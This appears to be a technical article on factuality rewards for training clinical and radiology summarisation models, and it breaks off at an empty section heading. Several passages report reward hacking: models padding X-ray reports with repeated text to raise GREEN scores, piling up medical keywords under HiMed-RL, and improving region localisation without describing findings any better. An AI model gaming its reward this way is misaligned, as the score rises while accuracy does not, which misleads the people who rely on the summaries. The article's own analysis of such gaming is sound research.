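# Factuality rewards for clinical and technical summaries: checking against a gold summary or against the source document

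## Two ways to check a summary during training

Hospitals and laboratories produce far more text than anyone has time to read, and language models can condense much of it. They can turn a radiologist's findings into a short impression, a week of ward notes into a discharge summary, a recorded consultation into a clinical note, or a scientific paper into an abstract. The summaries read well but still contain factual errors. To reduce these errors, developers can train the model further with a factuality reward, a number that a program computes for each summary and that should rise with the summary's accuracy.

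The program can check a summary against a gold summary or against the source. A gold summary, or reference, is one that a human expert wrote for the same document. A reference-grounded reward measures how closely the model's summary agrees with it. The source is the document itself, which may be a findings section, patient record, transcript or paper. A source-grounded reward measures whether the source supports what the summary states. Often a checker (a trained classifier or a second language model) judges whether the source entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true if the source is true. Another method is to answer the same questions from each text and compare the answers. Many rewards of either kind first split the text into claims, short statements of fact that the checker can judge one at a time.

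The two checks can rank the same summaries in opposite orders. This disagreement matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well.

### Why a program does the scoring

Clinicians are the natural judges of clinical summaries, but their time is scarce. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, report that a clinician took ten minutes on average to grade one summary of a patient's earlier visits on a nine-part quality form. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, paid six clinicians $30 an hour to mark errors in summaries of hospital stays, and about ten hours of work over four days yielded 29 annotated summaries.

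Training needs several orders of magnitude more. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write reports from chest X-rays, a neighbouring task where the input is an image instead of text. For one model, they sampled four reports for each of 80,000 training examples, or 320,000 reports in total. Even at one minute per report, a radiologist would need more than 5,000 hours to score them. Hein and colleagues call the cost of such feedback prohibitive, and they scored the reports automatically against ones that radiologists had already written as part of their work.

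An automatic judge is cheap by comparison. The best one that Croxford and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its prompt, graded a summary in 22 seconds for about 5 cents. Its intraclass correlation with the human graders was 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is a good result, but the test used only 40 summaries, and some of the researchers work for Epic Systems, which sells health-record software. The test also covered only ordinary summaries, and the judge may agree less with physicians on summaries from a model that has trained against it for thousands of steps.

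### From a score to a training signal

A score is one number for a whole summary, with no indication of which words to change. Reinforcement learning gets round this by trial: the model writes several summaries, the program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more probable. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For each input the model samples a group of G outputs. The program gives output i a reward rᵢ, and the method converts it into an advantage:

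Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

In the basic version every token of output i receives the same advantage. A positive value makes the output more probable and a negative value makes it less so. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate what score to expect. GRPO takes the group's average as that estimate and saves the memory. Its objective, to be maximised, is the average over the group of

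min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

Here ρᵢ is the probability of output i under the current model divided by its probability under the version that sampled it, and the clipping limits how much a single update can gain from moving that ratio. The last term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and it subtracts a multiple β of that distance. (The technical literature calls the frozen copy the "reference model". It has nothing to do with a reference summary.)

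Every reward is an imperfect stand-in, so the penalty keeps the model near its starting point, where it has less room to find strange text that happens to score well. The penalty doesn't always prevent training from collapsing. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question and a β of 0.04. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026), which trained models to answer clinical questions, used only 4 outputs and a β of 0.05, and GRPO training of its 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in every configuration. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) drops the penalty to leave the model freer to explore.

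Because the advantage is relative, only score differences within a group affect the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that if most outputs in a group get the same score, the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of them were wrong. A checker that passes nearly everything therefore gives almost no training signal. Developers can also add several scores together. *ASCRIBE* (2026), a system for Thai clinical notes, applies GRPO to five automatic rewards, including one for the note's format and one for whether the consultation transcript supports the note's statements.

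The second route from score to training signal needs only a ranking. Hein and colleagues took the four reports for each X-ray, scored each against the radiologist's report, labelled the highest "chosen" and the lowest "rejected", and discarded the example if all four tied. They then trained on the pairs, in the simplest case with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

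where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the starting model, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen report gains probability relative to the rejected one. The starting model appears inside the formula, so DPO has a tether of its own and needs no separate KL term. *μ²Tokenizer* (2025) follows much the same recipe for reports on CT scans, with the same score for ranking: GREEN, a language-model metric that looks for clinically significant discrepancies between a generated report and the radiologist's.

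The X-ray experiment also produced a case of reward hacking, or gaming, in which the score rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. Before the extra training, one of the models, CheXagent, wrote reports averaging 56 words. After DPO on pairs ranked by GREEN, the configuration with the best GREEN score averaged 140 words, compared with 58 for the radiologists, and most of the added text was repetition. Hein and colleagues responded by dividing GREEN by the ratio of the report's length to the radiologist's whenever that ratio exceeded 1. When they chose the training settings by this corrected score, the average fell to 69 words.

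A separate check of 14 standard X-ray labels gave a less expected result. DPO raised CheXagent's average from 47.9 to 53.7 when the training pairs were ranked with BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity with no medical content, and to 51.4 when they were ranked with GREEN. Hein and colleagues suspect that the model over-optimised GREEN. A reward with more clinical knowledge is therefore not necessarily better for training.

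### Kinds of error

How well a reward works depends on which errors it detects. Two kinds of error concern what the summary asserts. A contradiction is a claim that conflicts with the source. An unsupported addition is a claim that is neither stated nor implied in the source, though it may be true. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FAMESUMM*, call these intrinsic and extrinsic errors, respectively. They generated summaries for 300 samples from three collections (health questions, radiology reports and Chinese doctor–patient dialogues) and classified the errors by hand. One summary gave a 17-year-old's height as 1717 cm instead of 176 cm. Another stated that a test can detect a lung disease in its latent phase, when the doctor had said it cannot. They found faithfulness errors in 47% of the samples, with extrinsic errors in 34.5% and intrinsic errors in 12.5%.

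That balance differed in the hospital summaries that Adams and colleagues examined, where clinicians marked 11% of the medical elements as having incorrect details and only 4% as absent from the notes. The models in both studies are now old, so the proportions are better evidence of how much the task matters than of how current systems perform.

A subtler fault is changed certainty, where the summary states a claim more firmly or more weakly than the source does, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". The closest category in Zhang and colleagues' scheme covers questions that become statements. For example, a patient asked whether poor control of a condition could leave a baby with cerebral palsy, and the summary asserted that it would. Such errors were rare in their sample, at 0.75%, but the category is narrow.

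An omission is a fact that belongs in the summary but is missing from it. It is critical if leaving it out could change the patient's care. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 generated notes with the consultation transcripts and label an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could alter diagnosis or management. Adams and colleagues defined "critical" by possible harm to the patient's present and future treatment. Their category of missing details covers only important information left out about something the summary mentions, so it excludes omissions such as a condition the summary never mentions.

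The counts from Asgari and colleagues at the company Tortus AI show why omissions deserve as much attention as inventions. The doctors found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), and 84 of those cases were major. They found that 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) had been omitted, and 286 of those omissions were major. An invention was more likely to be major than an omission was, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions.

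Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, calls the corresponding qualities faithfulness and completeness. A faithful summary represents the record accurately, a complete one represents its full context, and safe use in a hospital requires both. But a simple score can measure one while the other gets worse.

### Three overlapping sets of facts

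The trade-off is easier to see if the source, gold summary and generated summary are drawn as three overlapping circles, each a set of facts. A fact in the source and the gold summary but not in the generated summary is an omission. A fact in the generated summary but not in the source is either an unsupported addition or a contradiction, and both fall in the same region of the diagram.

Precision is the share of the summary's claims that pass the check, and recall is the share of the wanted claims that the summary contains. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. Each measure comes in two versions:

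- Source precision divides the number of the summary's claims that the source supports by the number of claims in the summary. Source recall divides it by the number of facts in the source.
- Reference precision divides the number of claims shared with the gold summary by the number of claims in the generated summary. Reference recall divides it by the number of facts in the gold summary.

Source recall is an odd thing to maximise because a summary is supposed to leave most of the source out. A text with perfect source precision and perfect source recall would have to contain everything in the source. Reference recall has a more sensible target, but it depends on what one author chose to include, and another clinician might have written a different summary that was just as good.

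Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization*, combined the two checks. They generated sections of a discharge summary from the earlier notes of a hospital stay. They wanted summaries faithful to those notes, since a statement that clinicians cannot trace is a problem even if it is true. But faithfulness alone is trivial to achieve, because copying the first three sentences of the record gives a summary that is faithful by definition, though perhaps useless. So they gave credit only for facts that appear in the source, the gold summary and the generated summary. Faithfulness-adjusted precision is the number of such facts divided by the number of facts in the generated summary. Faithfulness-adjusted recall is the same number divided by the number of facts that the source and the gold summary share. A generated summary therefore gets no credit for including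 a fact that is in the gold summary but not the source, and omitting that fact does not lower its recall.

They combined the two in a weighted mean, with P for adjusted precision and R for adjusted recall:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

The subscript 3 reflects Shing and colleagues' judgment that recall is three times as important as precision. They reason that a clinician can skip or delete an irrelevant sentence but cannot easily notice a missing one. This argument is sound for irrelevant facts that come from the record, but weaker for invented ones, which a busy reader may not recognise as inventions. They report inventions separately, as the share of the summary found in neither the source nor the gold summary. They chose the weight of 3 themselves and planned to revisit it with clinicians.

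Their results show a benefit and a drawback of weighting recall more heavily than precision, as F₃ does. On the "chief complaint" section, a simple rule that looked for a matching section heading in earlier notes scored 97.4% adjusted precision, but most of what it extracted was the heading with nothing under it. Its recall was 49.7%, which lowered its F₃ to 52.2%. On the "history of present illness" section, an extractor with 27.6% precision and 88.8% recall had a slightly higher F₃ (72.7%) than one with 54.4% precision and 74.5% recall (71.9%), although nearly three quarters of the first extractor's output was irrelevant.

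A program cannot directly count the facts in the diagram, so Shing and colleagues counted the medical terms that a recognition tool found in each text. "Pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" contain the same term, so a measure based on overlapping terms, and any reward that uses it, can miss a reversed diagnosis.

### Four summaries of one source

Suppose a source contains 20 facts, 2 of them critical. The gold summary contains 8 facts, of which 7 are in the source, including both critical ones, and 1 is not. (Real gold summaries contain such unsupported facts. In an example from Shing and colleagues, the clinician's list of past conditions includes angina, which does not appear in the earlier notes.) A model produces four summaries. Summary A contains the 7 shared facts and 1 invented fact. B contains 4 of the shared facts but neither critical one. C copies 10 facts from the source, of which 3 are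 in the gold summary and 1 is critical. D is identical to the gold summary.

| Summary | Critical facts kept | Source precision | Source F1 | Reference F1 | Adjusted F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 7 shared facts, 1 invention | 2 of 2 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.99 |
| B: 4 safe facts | 0 of 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| C: 10 copied facts | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| D: the gold summary | 2 of 2 | 0.875 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.99 |

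B, which omits everything critical, and C, which copies the source, both get perfect source precision. This metric doesn't penalise omissions, so leaving out a doubtful fact can only help the score. Source F1 penalises B's brevity, but it ranks C highest because copying more of the source increases recall. Reference F1 ranks D highest. It counts A's invented fact as an error but the gold summary's unsupported fact as correct, though a reader with only the record could verify neither.

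A fifth summary containing only the 7 shared facts would be the one to want here. Its source precision of 1 ties with B and C. Its source F1 is 0.52, below C. Its reference F1 is 0.93, below D, so a model trained on that reward would gain by learning to add the unsupported fact. Adjusted F₃ is the only one of the four measures that puts this summary alone in first place, with a score of 1. Its lead over A and D is small, because one invented fact lowers the score by only about 0.014. Omitting one of the 7 shared facts would lower it by about 0.13, roughly nine times as much. None of the measures gives the critical facts extra weight, so B's scores would be the same if it had swapped two of its safe facts for the two critical ones.

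GRPO scores each summary relative to the others in its group. If A to D form one group and source precision is the reward, the mean is 0.9375 and the standard deviation is 0.0625, so B and C get an advantage of +1 and A and D get −1. One unsupported claim in eight therefore makes the summaries with both critical facts less probable and the summary with neither more probable. With source F1, C gets +1.4, B gets −1.4, and A and D get 0. With reference F1, the advantages are +1.1 for D, +0.6 for A, −0.2 for B and −1.5 for C. A method that trains on the best and worst summaries in each group would favour D over C under reference F1, and C over B under source F1. Under source precision, two summaries tie for best and two for worst, so the method could well pick B as the preferred summary and A as the rejected one.

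## Radiology summaries rewarded for agreeing with the radiologist

A chest X-ray report usually has a findings section, which describes the image in detail, and an impression, which condenses the findings into the few statements that matter most for treatment. Radiologists routinely write both, so a hospital archive supplies hundreds of thousands of sources with gold summaries. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) used two such archives to train a summariser directly on a factual-correctness reward. They believed this was the first attempt to do so. (A different team wrote *FAMESUMM*.) An earlier model for the same task had made factual errors in about 30% of its summaries.

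The team used 130,850 reports from Stanford University Hospital and 139,654 from Rhode Island Hospital, and tested each model on reports written later than those it was trained on. The summariser was a small recurrent network that could copy words from the findings. It predates today's large language models, so its scores are outdated. The reward is still relevant because later radiology rewards keep its basic design and several of its weaknesses.

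### From a summary to a list of findings

The common automatic score for summaries at the time was ROUGE. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and computes an F1 from the length of that sequence. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example the findings describe a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The radiologist's impression reads "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue." A summary that says "no pneumothorax is observed" and then repeats the second sentence scores 0.77. A correct but wordier summary, "pneumothorax is observed on radiograph. bilateral pleural effusions continue to be seen", scores 0.44. (A plain word count gives 0.80 and 0.63 instead, but the false summary still wins.)

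To catch such errors they used the CheXpert labeller, a program that parses each sentence of a report and applies hand-written rules to decide whether the text reports each of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Its overall F1 against radiologists' own labels was above 95%. The output for one summary is a fact vector v = (v₁, …, vₘ), where vᵢ is 1 if the summary reports observation i as present and 0 if not. (The labeller also has an "uncertain" status, which the team counted as present.) If v comes from the gold summary and v̂ from the generated one, the factual accuracy of the generated summary is

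s = (number of observations i for which v̂ᵢ = vᵢ) / m

The full reward adds this to the word overlap:

r = λ₁ · ROUGE-L + λ₂ · s

A third term in the training loss, with weight λ₃, trains the model on ordinary next-word prediction of the radiologists' impressions, because earlier work had found that training on reward alone can make summaries hard to read. The three weights were 0.97, 0.97 and 0.03. At each step the model writes one summary by sampling and another by picking the most probable word each time. The program subtracts the second summary's reward from the first's, so the second reward serves as a baseline, as the group average does in GRPO.

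In the pneumothorax example, the fact reward is too weak to offset ROUGE-L. Zhang and colleagues used nine of the labels at Stanford, and the false summary is wrong on only one of them, so its factual accuracy is 8/9, or 0.89, compared with 1 for the true summary. The fact reward is therefore 0.11 higher for the true summary, but ROUGE-L is 0.33 higher for the false one. With equal weights, the combined reward is about 1.61 for the false summary and 1.40 for the true one.

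### Results at two hospitals

The team measured the outcome with a factual F1. For each observation, they computed the F1 of the labels of all generated summaries in the test set against those of the gold summaries, then averaged over the observations.

| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
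| + ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| + fact reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| + both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Training with each reward gave the best score on the measure closest to it, and combining the two gave scores in between. With both rewards, the Stanford F1 rose from 69.5 to 82.9 for pneumothorax and from 58.4 to 70.9 for edema (fluid in the lungs), but hardly changed for pneumonia. The gains for individual conditions varied a good deal between training runs, although the total stayed about the same.

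The fact reward and the factual F1 use the same labeller, so some of the gain could come from wording that suits the labeller's rules. As an independent check, two board-certified radiologists read the full findings for 50 Stanford cases and ranked three summaries without being told the source of each: the original radiologist's, the baseline's and the one from the model trained on both rewards.

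| Model with both rewards, compared with | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: fluency | 7% | 60% | 33% |
| Baseline: factual correctness and completeness | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Baseline: overall quality | 48% | 24% | 28% |
| Radiologist: fluency | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Radiologist: factual correctness and completeness | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Radiologist: overall quality | 44% | 17% | 39% |

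The judges could see the source, which the reward had never used. Rewarding agreement with the gold summary therefore also produced agreement with the source, at least on average. With only 50 cases, the near-ties with the radiologists are weak evidence that the model matched them. The loss in fluency is clearer. For example, one of the model's published summaries ends "atelectasis or aspiration or aspiration".

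### Why word overlap improved the facts

Surprisingly, rewarding ROUGE-L alone achieved 7.3 of the 10 points that the fact reward gained at Stanford and 4.0 of the 6.1 at Rhode Island, even though a single wrong "no" barely lowers the ROUGE-L score. The ROUGE-L reward did not use the labeller, although the team did use the average of factual F1 and ROUGE to decide when to stop each run.

The baseline's reliance on stock phrases probably explains this. It wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries of the Stanford validation reports, regardless of the findings, while radiologists wrote it in 17% of theirs. Training on next-word prediction encourages this because each word of a stock phrase is a safe guess and the summary is never scored as a whole. Under a separate language model trained on about 222,000 impressions written by radiologists, the baseline's text had a perplexity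 of 4.8, against 6.7 for the radiologists' own (lower means more predictable). With both rewards, the perplexity was 6.5 and the stock phrase appeared in 24% of summaries. The judges may therefore have found the rewarded summaries less fluent partly because they repeated stock phrases less often.

ROUGE-L scores the whole summary. The stock phrase shares almost no words with an impression such as "increased moderate pulmonary edema with small bilateral pleural effusions", so a model can raise its score only by naming the edema and the effusions. Because impressions are terse and most of their content words are findings, more overlap usually means fewer omissions. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often the model trained on ROUGE-L alone used the stock phrase, so this explanation is an inference for that model.

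*REVA-PO* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained models to write reports from chest X-rays, using either a clinical metric or BLEU-4 as the reward. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of up to four words. Training on the clinical metric raised scores on that metric but led to worse scores on the other language and clinical measures than training on BLEU-4 did.

### Errors that cost nothing

The fact vector contains only observations the labeller looks for, and not all of those. Zhang and colleagues removed observations that were positive in fewer than 3% of validation reports, because their F1 scores varied greatly between runs, and two more that they considered ambiguous. The nine Stanford labels leave out lung lesions, fractures and support devices such as tubes and pacemaker leads, so a summary that omits a possible tumour loses nothing on the fact reward. In the pneumothorax example, the findings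 begin with a lead that has moved, possibly into a large vein below the heart. None of the Stanford labels covers the lead, and the radiologist's impression, as printed, doesn't mention it either.

The vector also leaves out location and severity, so "small left pleural effusion" and "large right pleural effusion" produce the same vector. Only errors that flip an observation between present and absent count, and Zhang and colleagues left wrong adjectives to future work. ROUGE-L penalizes a wrong "left" or "large", but only as one word among many.

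Rare conditions also inflate the accuracy score. If an observation is present in 3% of reports, a model that never mentions it will be right 97% of the time but have an F1 of zero. Zhang and colleagues evaluated with F1 for this reason, but they kept the accuracy formula in the reward. In one Rhode Island example, the findings state that an opacity in the right lung "is no longer evident", and the radiologist's impression is that there is no acute abnormality. The baseline scored 0.75 even though it reported the opacity as still there and suggested pneumonia as one possible cause.

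The imbalance between examples is a bigger problem for training than the high average score, which does little harm by itself because subtracting the baseline cancels whatever the two summaries have in common. Mentioning the condition that is present in 3% of reports can raise the reward only for those reports, and can only lower it for the other 97%. The reward therefore does little to encourage mentioning a rare condition in uncertain cases. It also weights the labels equally, so missing a pneumothorax lowers the reward by one ninth, the same as missing an enlarged heart.

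### What happens to a missed finding

Unlike a reward based on source precision, factual accuracy gives the model a reason to include particular findings. If the gold summary reports an effusion and the generated summary doesn't, then vᵢ is 1 and v̂ᵢ is 0, and the mismatch lowers the reward as much as an invented effusion would. The model can omit a finding without penalty only if the radiologist omitted it too.

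Under that condition, a finding that appears in the source but not in the impression has vᵢ = 0, so omitting it has no penalty and including it counts as an error. Another Stanford report covers three X-rays taken in sequence. Its findings describe an enlarged heart, effusions and mild edema, all unchanged, and then a new opacity at the base of the left lung in the last image. The radiologist's impression mentions only the opacity and its likely causes. The baseline's summary mentions the heart, the effusions and the edema, and all three statements count as errors even though they are true.

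The penalty is reasonable here because the new opacity is the important finding and the baseline missed it. In *FactReranker*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2023) note that findings often contain many facts that the impression leaves out. In one of their examples, the findings mention low lung volumes and an old, unchanged calcified nodule, but the impression reports only that there is no acute process. Rewarding the model for matching the radiologist's selection teaches it to leave such details out, which source precision cannot do, but also teaches it to repeat the radiologist's oversights.

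The gold summary was also the more practical choice. The CheXpert labeller works best on the compressed language of impressions, and Zhang and colleagues found it less accurate on findings sections, so a fact vector taken from the source would have been a less reliable standard.

### From labels to a graph

Most later work moved from summarising findings to writing the report from the X-ray itself. A text-based checker cannot read an image, so the obvious comparison is with the radiologist's report. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) describes one early step, which was to reward matching medical terms instead of a fixed set of labels. A stricter version also used an entailment model to compare the meaning of the sentences containing those terms. The comparison was still between the generated report and the radiologist's, so the reward remained reference-grounded.

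Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, replaced the labels with a graph. They built on RadGraph, a set of 500 reports in which radiologists had marked 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. An entity is either a body part or an observation, and each observation is present, absent or uncertain. Relations connect them: an opacity is *located at* a lobe, "increased" *modifies* the opacity, and the opacity is *suggestive of* an infection. A language model trained on these annotations turns any report into such a graph, and the reward is the F1 between the generated graph and the radiologist's. The team tried three versions:

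- The first compares the entities and their status, for example (pneumothorax, absent).
- The second adds a flag for whether any relation starts from the entity, for example (opacity, present, 1).
- The third requires the relation itself to match, including its type and the entity at the other end.

They trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports, and checked the results with a separate F1 on five common observations. Next-word prediction alone scored 44.8. The three rewards raised this to 59.4, 62.2 and 51.4, against 56.7 for the earlier term-matching rewards. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect the third and strictest reward did worst because it gave too little credit. Only 20.4% of the relations its model generated matched exactly, and the rest earned nothing even when partly right. Two radiologists compared up to a hundred pairs of reports and on average preferred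 the second version to the model trained on term matching with entailment.

The winning version still misses some location errors. "Opacity at the apex, edema at the base" and "edema at the apex, opacity at the base" (the apex is the top of the lung) contain the same entities with the same status. In both reports, a relation starts from each observation and none starts from either body part, so they get the same score. The third version distinguishes them, but it worked less well as a training reward. In the best model, recall averaged 40.9% for the common entities but only 18.7% for relations.

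Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a reward built from entities, used on its own, would also encourage ungrammatical strings of anatomical and medical words. They therefore weighted it at 0.495, with the same weight for BERTScore (the general similarity measure that Hein and colleagues also used) and 0.01 for next-word prediction. *REVA-PO* gives an example from 2026 in which an incoherent report gets a higher RadGraph score than a more readable and clinically useful one.

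The reward has had a smaller effect in summarisation itself. On MIMIC-CXR impressions, Xie and colleagues compared BART, a pretrained language model with no factual reward, with a system trained on the RadGraph reward. BART's RadGraph score was 46.0 and the trained system's was 48.2, while ROUGE-L was 47.1 for both. They then had BART write ten candidates per report and used the gold summary to pick the one with the best RadGraph score, which raised the average to 64.4. BART could already write summaries that scored much higher than the ones it ranked first, and the reward had closed only a small part of that gap. Their own method trains a second model to predict the gold summary's facts from the findings and choose a candidate based on that prediction. They report a 4.84% gain in RadGraph score over earlier reinforcement-learning methods.

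### Preference tuning and longer reports

Rewards that compare texts with a gold summary can make the output longer or shorter. In the RadGraph experiment, the median report was 25% shorter than the radiologists' after training with next-word prediction, and 7% shorter with the best reward. Rewarding recall made the reports longer, but exceeding the radiologists' length would have added little reward because the reward compares sets, in which a repeated finding counts once.

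Hein and colleagues found that preference tuning on GREEN with DPO lengthened reports from 56 to 140 words. They tried four other algorithms on the same pairs, and with each one the settings with the best GREEN score also produced longer reports, though the increases were smaller. Average lengths ranged from 63 to 112 words, and the longest came from a version of DPO with its own length penalty. When BERTScore ranked the pairs instead, longer reports did not tend to score higher.

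The training pairs alone don't explain the growth in report length. For CheXagent, the average lengths of the chosen and rejected reports differed by only 6.9% under GREEN, yet DPO made the model's reports two and a half times as long. For its successor, CheXagent-2, the difference was 19.3%, but the reports grew only from 47 words to 61. Radiologists averaged 58, so most of that increase brought the reports up to the radiologists' length. Whether a longer report is a sign of gaming depends on how long the model's reports were before DPO and on what the extra words contain.

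Hein and colleagues used the length-corrected GREEN only to choose between finished training runs. They lacked the computing power to rank the preference pairs again with it. The selected runs produced much shorter text, at 54 to 69 words, but had been trained on the same preferences. The results therefore don't show what would happen if the correction were part of the reward.

The results for the second model, CheXagent-2, also qualify the finding that BERTScore was a better judge than GREEN. Its average on the X-ray labels went from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN and to 55.0 with BERTScore, though few of the changes were statistically significant. A radiologist colour-coded the generated reports in three cases, from which Hein and colleagues concluded that GREEN seemed the better judge. They acknowledge that a proper evaluation would need a larger study with radiologists.

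### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

How to balance word overlap and factual accuracy is still unresolved. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained on a clinical F1 reward alone and reached a clinical F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 of 0.046. Mixing in a word-overlap reward from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 and lowered clinical F1 to 0.510. Training on clinical F1 first and adding the overlap reward later gave a clinical F1 of 0.516 and a BLEU-4 of 0.097. The paper presents the mixed reward as a conflict between accuracy and style, but a difference of 0.004 in clinical F1 is weak evidence for that. The gain in BLEU-4 from adding the overlap reward later was much larger, at 0.016.

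Other recent rewards also score things that labels miss. *RadHiera* (2025) scores the impression section in a way that takes severity into account, and separately scores its agreement with the findings section. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a separate reward for pointing to the right region of the image. It warns that the model can get better at locating a region without describing it more accurately, and interprets this as reward hacking.

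Some of the added reward terms don't depend on the radiologist's report. *DobicVLM* (2026) gives 30% of its reward for the correct section headings, 30% for mentioning listed anatomical terms, 5% for a length within set limits, and 35% for ROUGE-L between the generated impression and the radiologist's. A report of acceptable length with the right headings that called every listed structure normal could score at least 0.65 out of 1 for any patient.

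Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond N-grams*, describe a more elaborate reward called HiMed-RL, with three levels. The lowest is a version of BLEU. The middle one adds ROUGE-L to METEOR, a word-matching score that allows for synonyms, and pays a bonus for each keyword from standard medical vocabularies. At the top, a 30-billion-parameter language model compares the generated report with the radiologist's and grades it for accuracy, relevance and completeness. The overall formula is

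R(t) = α₁(t) · R_low + α₂(t) · R_semantic, with α₁(t) = max(1 − t/T, 0.1) and α₂(t) = 1 − α₁(t)

where R_low combines the two lower levels with a check of the format, R_semantic is the language model's grade, t is the training step and T is 10,000. The weight moves gradually from wording to meaning. Training uses GRPO with 16 reports per input.

The keyword bonus is capped to stop the model from increasing it by repeating keywords. But the bonus depends only on whether the keyword occurs in the generated report. "Pneumothorax" earns the same bonus whether the radiologist saw one, ruled one out or never mentioned it, and "no pneumothorax" earns it too. Early in training, when the lower levels had most of the weight, the model wrote a report that described widespread opacities but also said the lungs were clear. It concluded with pneumonia and heart failure, neither of which matched the radiologist's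 report. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking by piling up medical terms. A report from later in training, when the language model's grade counted for more, was coherent and close to the radiologist's.

The measured benefit is modest. The model scored 0.525 with fixed equal weights and 0.544 with the moving weights on RaTEScore, a metric that emphasises medical entities. Adding the language model's grade raised ROUGE-L from 0.258 to 0.271 on MIMIC-CXR, but ROUGE-L is an odd test of a component meant to go beyond word matching, especially as it is itself part of the reward. The preprint also claims a 12.1% improvement over the second-best model on an unfamiliar set of X-rays. Its table shows 0.371 for HiMed-RL and 0.348 for the runner-up, a gain of 6.6%; the 12.1% matches a comparison with a weaker model. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026 puts the improvement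 at 10.8%. All these figures come from automatic metrics. No radiologist compared the reports, whereas two radiologists did so for the much simpler reward of 2019.

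## Errors in gold summaries: clinicians' notes checked against transcripts

The radiology rewards all treat the radiologist's text as the right answer. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked whether that trust is justified for clinicians' notes when the source is a recorded consultation. They needed accurate notes to plant errors in when testing AI judges, and they began with two public collections that pair consultations with clinicians' notes. PriMock57 contains 57 mock consultations between UK primary-care clinicians and actors playing patients. The team also sampled 48 simulated US outpatient visits from ACI-Bench. They dropped consultations for which they could not extract a reliable list of facts, which left 53 notes from PriMock57 and 45 from ACI-Bench.

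Language models audited the clinicians' notes. One model read each transcript and listed the facts a note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each, and three more model calls checked the list. An auditing model then compared the clinician's note with the transcript and the list. It sorted the discrepancies into four kinds and marked each as material if it could change patient understanding or management. It was instructed not to penalise valid paraphrase.

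Each of the 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

| Kind of discrepancy | PriMock57, all | PriMock57, material | ACI-Bench, all | ACI-Bench, material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 574 | 310 | 356 | 185 |
| Error | 195 | 139 | 98 | 57 |
| Unsupported statement | 154 | 60 | 193 | 42 |
| Hardened uncertainty | 107 | 57 | 56 | 36 |
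| Total | 1,030 | 566 | 703 | 320 |

Hardened uncertainty is a form of changed certainty in which the note states without hedging something that was hedged in the transcript. In one case, the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. Missing facts account for more than half of the discrepancies in each collection. Across both collections, the auditor marked 67% of the errors as material, compared with only 29% of the unsupported statements.

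### How reliable the audit is

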